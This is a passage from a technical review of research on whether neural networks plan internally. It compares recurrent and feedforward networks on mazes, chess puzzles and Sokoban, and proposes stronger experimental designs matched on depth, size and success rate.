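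Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. A simpler possibility is that the later layers keep only what they need to predict an evaluation. These layers might also contain information about future moves, but the probes could not have found it because they tested only for features of the current position. The study therefore provides no evidence for or against look-ahead.

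Other recent work has studied the internals of different strong chess transformers. Lin and colleagues traced the computations of a Leela network. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found interpretable features for tactics, such as attacking two pieces at once, in a network that predicts human moves. They argue that their design makes such analysis easier because every token corresponds to a square and the network scores moves by their starting and destination squares.

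The networks of Ruoss and colleagues also have a token for each square, so researchers could patch one square at a time, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela. But Leela's way of scoring moves makes it useful to store information about a move on the squares involved. The action-value networks receive the move as a separate token and output only its value, so they might store information about future moves elsewhere. Finding no effect from patching the square of a future move would therefore be much weaker evidence against look-ahead in these networks than in Leela.

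A behavioural test would be easier to start with. The action-value networks score every legal move separately, so researchers could apply the test from the three-knights example to real sacrifice puzzles. As a control, they would also need to make equally small changes to the position that leave the follow-up intact. If the sacrifice's score fell only when the follow-up became impossible, researchers could no longer safely presume that the network does not look ahead.

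## Comparisons matched on depth, size or success rate

Researchers can narrow down what explains a difference between two networks by giving them the same depth, or by comparing them at points in training where they solve the same share of problems. One group of studies compared networks of equal depth on bit strings, mazes and chess puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues published success rates for their Sokoban agents, so researchers can compare agents that succeed equally often.

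### Equal depth, with and without shared weights

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on easy problems and tested them on harder ones. Their feedforward networks were ResNets with four convolutional layers in each block. Their recurrent networks had the same layers in the same order but used one set of weights for every block. This was the only difference between the two kinds during training. The team measured effective depth, the number of layers a network applies in sequence, whether or not each layer has its own weights. With one input layer and three output layers,

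effective depth = 1 + 4 × blocks + 3

A recurrent network that repeats its block ten times has the same effective depth, 44, as a feedforward network with ten separate blocks. Each problem is a single picture or string, so memory between game steps does not affect the comparison.

The networks learned three tasks. In prefix sums, the network receives a string of bits and must report at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The team trained on 32-bit strings and tested on longer ones. In mazes, it trained on 9×9 grids and tested on 13×13. In chess, it trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles in a Lichess collection and tested on harder ones. The networks had to give only the first move of each solution.

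At equal depth, the recurrent networks did better on the larger mazes, but not by much:

| Effective depth | Recurrent | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| 24 | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| 28 | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| 36 | 23.0% | 17.7% |
| 44 | 29.7% | 22.5% |

The feedforward networks had many more parameters, so a shortage of parameters can't explain why they did worse. Both kinds of network solved more than 97% of new mazes of the training size and more than 99% of new 32-bit strings. On these two tasks, the networks had equal depth and nearly equal success on ordinary problems. None of the comparisons between Sokoban agents has both.

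The recurrent networks' lead grew much larger when they could repeat their block more often than in training. Those trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70% with five extra repetitions. The extra repetitions meant that the networks being compared no longer had equal depth, but the team also trained much deeper feedforward networks, with up to 528 layers, on prefix sums. The best of these solved 53% of 40-bit strings, while recurrent networks solved more than 90%. The deepest feedforward network was not the best one, so more layers would probably not have raised feedforward performance to the recurrent networks' level.

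Weight sharing seems to matter mainly when the test problems are larger than the training problems. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained and tested networks on mazes of the same size, and found that recurrent and feedforward networks of equal depth did almost equally well. Boxoban levels are all the same size, so the maze results give little reason to expect weight sharing alone to make a DRC perform differently from a ResNet.

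### Much larger problems

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) tried to extend this advantage to far larger problems. Earlier recurrent networks often lost a correct answer if they ran for too long, so the team made two changes. The first, recall, gives the network the original problem again at every repetition. The second, progressive loss, starts some of the training from a half-finished answer and rewards the network for improving it, so that it can't learn steps that work only at a particular repetition.

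| Network | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes | 512-bit strings | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 38.2% | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent | 85.6% | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Recurrent with recall | 99.9% | 82.7% | 96.2% | 82.1% |
| Recurrent with recall and progressive loss | 99.9% | 97.3% | 97.1% | 82.7% |

All four kinds of network solved more than 99.7% of new mazes and strings of the training size. The feedforward networks had an effective depth of 124 layers, the same as a plain recurrent network with 30 repetitions. Recall adds one layer to each repetition, so the recall networks ran 154 layers in training. On the 59×59 mazes, the best recall network peaked after 984 repetitions, or nearly 5,000 layers. A maze of that size can contain a path many hundreds of squares long, too long for 124 layers to trace one square at a time. The feedforward networks may therefore have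 scored zero only because they had too few layers.

The plain recurrent networks, which lack recall, also scored zero on these mazes, even though they could run for any number of steps. A researcher who compared only them with the feedforward networks might have concluded that recurrence doesn't help. The recurrent networks that did better had recall, as does the DRC, in which every layer receives the encoded picture at every tick. The Sokoban ResNet receives the picture only at its first layer, so comparing it with the DRC also measures the effect of repeated access to the board.

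The two recall networks are the closest match in the table. They have the same layers, parameters and depth and differ only in training, yet their average success on 59×59 mazes differs by 15 points. Without progressive loss, results also varied widely between training runs. *DART* (2026) likewise keeps the recurrent architecture and changes the training to improve performance on harder problems. Pairs like these could make very good comparison networks, because a difference in their internal workings could not come from their architecture.

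Chess is the task closest to planning, but the networks were not equally good at it to begin with. On new puzzles from the easy range, the best recurrent networks solved 94.2% and the feedforward ones 83.2%. On harder puzzles, these figures fell by 11.5 and 22.1 points. The feedforward networks seem to cope worse with difficulty by that measure, but the recurrent networks had the larger relative increase in failures, which tripled from 5.8% to 17.3%, while the feedforward networks' failures grew by a factor of 2.3. The difficulty ratings also come from human players, and Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledged that these may not reflect how much computation a puzzle needs.

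### What the maze networks had learned

A network that solves much larger problems by computing for longer seems to have learned a general procedure, and may be planning. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested how general the procedure was in a recall network that Bansal and colleagues had trained on 9×9 mazes. They confirmed that the network could solve mazes of up to 99×99, given 3,000 repetitions, and then changed features of the mazes other than size.

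In the training mazes, the starting square was always a dead end. When the start could have several open neighbours, the network's success on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. The training mazes also contained no loops, so only one route led to the goal. When Knutson and colleagues added loops, success dropped sharply, and more repetitions did not help.

The network's failures in mazes with loops revealed much about how it works. Knutson and colleagues compared its output with that of dead-end filling, the method that FAR AI's maze network used. The two agreed on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including many that both got wrong. Dead-end filling can't remove a loop, because a loop has no dead end, and the network also left loops in its answers. The two often differed on mazes with an open starting square, which dead-end filling can solve but the network often could not.

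Dead-end filling never compares alternative routes. A maze without loops has only one route to the goal, so comparing routes would first help in mazes with loops, and this network fails on those. Its large advantage over the feedforward networks therefore came from a procedure that scales with size but does not clearly count as planning.

In an example from Schwarzschild and colleagues' 2021 maze study, the network's output after four repetitions contained two routes leading from one end of the maze, and later repetitions narrowed them to one. The network could have been choosing between candidate plans, or it could have been filling dead ends, which would also leave two routes visible until it had finished closing one of them.

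Knutson and colleagues retrained networks on 9×9 mazes with loops, created by giving each wall a 1% chance of opening. Overall success rose dramatically, but the networks became worse at solving larger mazes, and the team could no longer match the networks' answers to a simple algorithm. The study's feedforward baseline had 8.89 million parameters, compared with 0.78 million for the recurrent network, but only 30 layers, so the comparison did not match the networks on depth.

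The DRC also has limits on larger problems. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their DRC(3,3) to larger boards and tested it on levels with a long zigzag corridor. It solved all of them up to 15×15 and none from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. A planner can fail this way if its plans fade over long distances. But the maze results show that success on larger boards would not have been strong evidence of planning either.

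### The presumed non-planner is the larger Sokoban network

In the Sokoban comparison, one might expect the ResNet to do worse because it is smaller or shallower. It is neither. The layer sizes that Taufeeque and colleagues give add up exactly to their published totals, so it is possible to work out where the parameters are and roughly how much each agent computes:

| | DRC(1,1) | DRC(3,3) | ResNet |
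|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.99 million | 1.29 million | 3.07 million |
| Parameters in convolutional and recurrent layers | 0.17 million | 0.46 million | 1.43 million |
| Those layers run in sequence per game step | 3 | 11 | 27 |
| Multiplications per game step | about 17 million | about 136 million | about 144 million |
| Memory between game steps | yes | yes | no |

The DRC(3,3) runs two encoder layers once and three recurrent layers three times each, for a total of 11 layer applications. The ResNet has 27 convolutional layers, in nine blocks of three. All three agents then use a fully connected layer and an output layer. Most of the DRC(3,3)'s parameters are in the fully connected layer, which takes the finished grid as input. In the layers before it, the ResNet has three times as many parameters as the DRC(3,3).

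The DRC(3,3) and the ResNet do almost the same amount of computation per step because the DRC(3,3) uses each recurrent weight three times. A shortage of parameters, depth or computation per step therefore can't explain the ResNet's lower scores. The DRC(3,3) catches up with the ResNet in depth only by carrying its work forward between game steps. After three steps, it has run 27 recurrent layers in sequence. The remaining differences include the DRC(3,3)'s memory, shared weights, gates, shortcut for spreading information across the board and repeated access to the picture.

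The DRC(1,1) does about an eighth of the DRC(3,3)'s computation per step, so capacity is an obvious explanation for its lower scores.

A useful alternative to exact matching is to give the presumed non-planner more resources than its rival. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a small recurrent agent with a ResNet that had about five times as many parameters and used about twice as much computation. The recurrent agent still reached higher final performance on every task. On the hardest tasks, its performance rose up to tenfold as recurrent steps increased from one to ten. These results are strong evidence that repeated computation helps for reasons other than network size, although that computation need not be planning.

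Researchers can isolate the effect of memory by comparing Sokoban agents that carry their memory from one game step to the next with agents that reset it. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* does this with ConvLSTM agents at fixed budgets of computation, so deeper agents have narrower layers. At the small budget, the recurrent agent with one layer had 128 channels and solved 86.0% of unfiltered levels, the one with four layers had 64 channels and solved 92.7%, and the one with 16 layers had 32 channels and solved 79.0%. The 16-layer agent may have done worst because of its narrow layers rather than its depth.

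### Equal success on unfiltered levels

Taufeeque and colleagues report how many levels their main DRC(3,3) and ResNet solved at four points in training. Both agents trained only on unfiltered levels, so the medium levels test them on harder problems:

| Training steps | ResNet, unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 18.6% | 95.4% | 47.9% |
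| 500 million | 93.1% | 39.7% | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 59.4% | 99.3% | 76.6% |

After equal amounts of training, the DRC's success rate on medium levels is 17 to 29 points higher than the other agent's. But both agents have recorded success rates of 95.4% and 97.9% on unfiltered levels, so they can also be compared when they are equally good at ordinary levels.

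When the agents are matched at a 95.4% success rate, the ResNet, the presumed non-planner, has trained for a billion steps and the DRC for 100 million. The ResNet solves 50.0% of medium levels and the DRC 47.9%, a 2.1-point lead for the ResNet. At 97.9%, after two billion steps for the ResNet and 500 million for the DRC, the ResNet solves 59.4% and the DRC 66.6%, a 7.2-point lead for the DRC. Which agent leads therefore depends on the success rate chosen for the match. Both matches remove most of the lead the DRC has at equal training, which suggests that much of the difference between the agents lies in how quickly they learn.

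In both comparisons matched on success rate, the ResNet still earned slightly more reward than the DRC on unfiltered levels, by 0.17 and 0.08. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so the difference equals about one or two steps per level. The DRC may lose these steps by pacing, or it may play less efficiently because it has had less training.

### How exact are the matches?

The unfiltered test set has only 1,000 levels, so a success rate of 95.4% means 46 failures and a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A rate of 97.9% means 21 failures and a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the two agents failed independently, the standard error of the difference between their success rates would be 0.9 points at the lower rate and 0.6 at the higher one. The actual standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because both agents tend to fail the same difficult levels.

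A small error in matching the networks on unfiltered levels can produce a large difference on medium levels, where success changes much faster. Between its last two checkpoints, the ResNet gained 2.5 points on unfiltered levels and 9.4 on medium ones. Between its first two, the DRC gained 2.5 and 18.7. An error of one point in the match therefore corresponds to roughly four to seven points on medium levels. At the lower match, an error of one standard error would change the medium-level gap by between 3.5 and 7 points, more than enough to account for the ResNet's 2.1-point lead. At the higher match, it would change the gap by between about 2.5 and 5 points, so the DRC's 7.2-point lead there is suggestive but not conclusive.

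Testing on more levels would mostly solve this problem. Guez and colleagues list 100,000 unfiltered levels that they kept out of training, and testing on all of them would reduce the standard error to less than 0.1 points. The medium results are already precise because the team tested on 50,000 levels.

Testing on more levels would not show how much the results depend on the training run. Taufeeque and colleagues trained each architecture from five random seeds, but these success rates come from the one copy of each that they chose to study in detail. In the small-budget results from *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, the standard deviation across three seeds was between 1.0 and 3.7 points on unfiltered levels. Those agents trained for only 50 million steps, and longer training may reduce the variation, but even a one-point difference between seeds could reverse the result at the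 lower match.

The agents were also at different stages of training. Taufeeque and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each update, to a hundredth of its starting value. At the higher match, the ResNet had completed this schedule while the DRC was a quarter of the way through. Reducing the learning rate usually improves a network's performance, so it is hard to say how well a "matched" DRC would have performed with a complete schedule of its own. The way Guez and colleagues selected the medium levels may also put the ResNet at a slight disadvantage.

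Neither gap is likely to reflect a reliable difference between the architectures. Across the team's many checkpoints, ResNets and DRCs that did equally well on easier levels did about equally well on harder ones. If the DRC plans and the ResNet doesn't, planning has no clear effect on harder levels beyond what success on easier ones would predict.

### Why equal success does not isolate planning

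That last result doesn't show that planning contributes little, because planning is one of the things that makes an agent successful. If a planner and a non-planner solve the same share of levels, the non-planner must make up for its lack of planning in some other way, such as better rules of thumb or more training. The comparison therefore has what statisticians call post-treatment bias, the error that comes from controlling for something that the cause under study has already affected.

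Suppose agent A's rules of thumb solve 80% of ordinary levels, and planning lets it solve three quarters of the rest, for a total of 95%. Agent B doesn't plan, so to match A's success rate, its rules of thumb alone must solve 95%. On harder levels, A's rules solve 30% and planning adds 21 points, so A solves 51%, while B's better rules solve 55%.

The comparison puts the planner, A, four points behind, but without planning, A's success on harder levels would fall from 51% to 30%. The matched comparison gives the effect of planning the wrong sign because B has rules that A doesn't have. A similar difference could explain the ResNet's small lead at 95.4%, when it had received ten times as much training as the DRC. Comparing agents after equal training has the opposite problem, since the measured effect of planning may include everything else that helps the DRC learn faster.

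Dyslexia researchers have faced a similar difficulty. Children with dyslexia do worse than their classmates at tasks such as separating the sounds in a word, but this could be because they have read less. Researchers therefore also compare them with younger children who read at the same level. If the children with dyslexia still do worse, their reading level can't be the explanation. If the two groups do equally well, the result is harder to interpret, because the older children may have reached that level differently, for example by memorising whole words.

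Matching networks on success rate is a good way to test whether a sign of planning is merely a side effect of good play, though it is a poor way to measure how much planning helps. Suppose researchers probed and steered the DRC after 100 million steps and the ResNet after a billion, when the two are equally successful on ordinary levels. If steering could change the DRC's route but not the ResNet's, success rate could not explain the difference. If steering worked equally well in both, the ResNet might also be a planner, or the test might not be specific to planning. Neither Sokoban team reports such a comparison.

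### A stronger design

A stronger study would use several comparison networks, because no single one can match a DRC(3,3) in everything. For example, the DRC's three recurrent layers have 446,400 parameters. Replacing them with nine layers of the same width that don't share weights would triple that number. Matching the DRC's parameter count at the same depth would mean narrowing each layer from 32 channels to about 18. Researchers could train both the larger version and the narrower one. If the DRC differed from both in the same way, neither parameter count nor width would be a likely explanation.

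A third comparison network should be a DRC(3,3) trained with its memory reset at every game step. It would have the same parameters, depth and computation per step as the original, so the two would differ only in memory between steps. The ResNet would still be worth including as a larger network with a different design.

Each architecture would need several training runs, with the run, not the level, as the unit of comparison. If success on medium levels varied between runs with a standard deviation of four points, five runs of each architecture would give a standard error of about 2.5 points for the difference in mean success. Five runs would then be enough to detect a seven-point gap but not a two-point gap.

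Researchers should match the networks at several success rates, such as 90%, 95% and 98%, not just where two published figures happen to coincide. They could save checkpoints frequently, measure success on the 100,000 held-out levels, and plot each run's success on medium levels against its success on unfiltered ones. Reporting the gap between the networks both at equal training and at equal success would show how much the conclusion depends on which of the two is matched.

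Researchers should then run the same internal tests on every network. As with checkpoints, they should probe all the networks on one shared set of recorded games and use random directions as a control for steering. Because activations differ in size between architectures, they should choose the steering strength separately for each network, using levels that aren't in the final test.

Where possible, the tests should also examine how the networks choose their moves. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the filters their DRC uses to extend its routes encode how each action changes a position, which they describe as part of a learned model of the game. Looking for such filters in a ResNet, or in a DRC without shared weights, would be laborious, but the evidence wouldn't depend on how well those networks play.

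To measure how much planning contributes to success, researchers would still need to disable it within a single network without changing anything else. This avoids post-treatment bias because the network keeps its own rules of thumb. Erasing the DRC's path channels comes close to this, and the team also erased other channels as a control, which helps rule out general damage. Running the same experiment on every network in the study would show whether the presumed non-planners also depend on stored or newly formed routes. For networks without memory, researchers would have to erase the routes between layers instead of between game steps, and check that too few layers remained to rebuild them.
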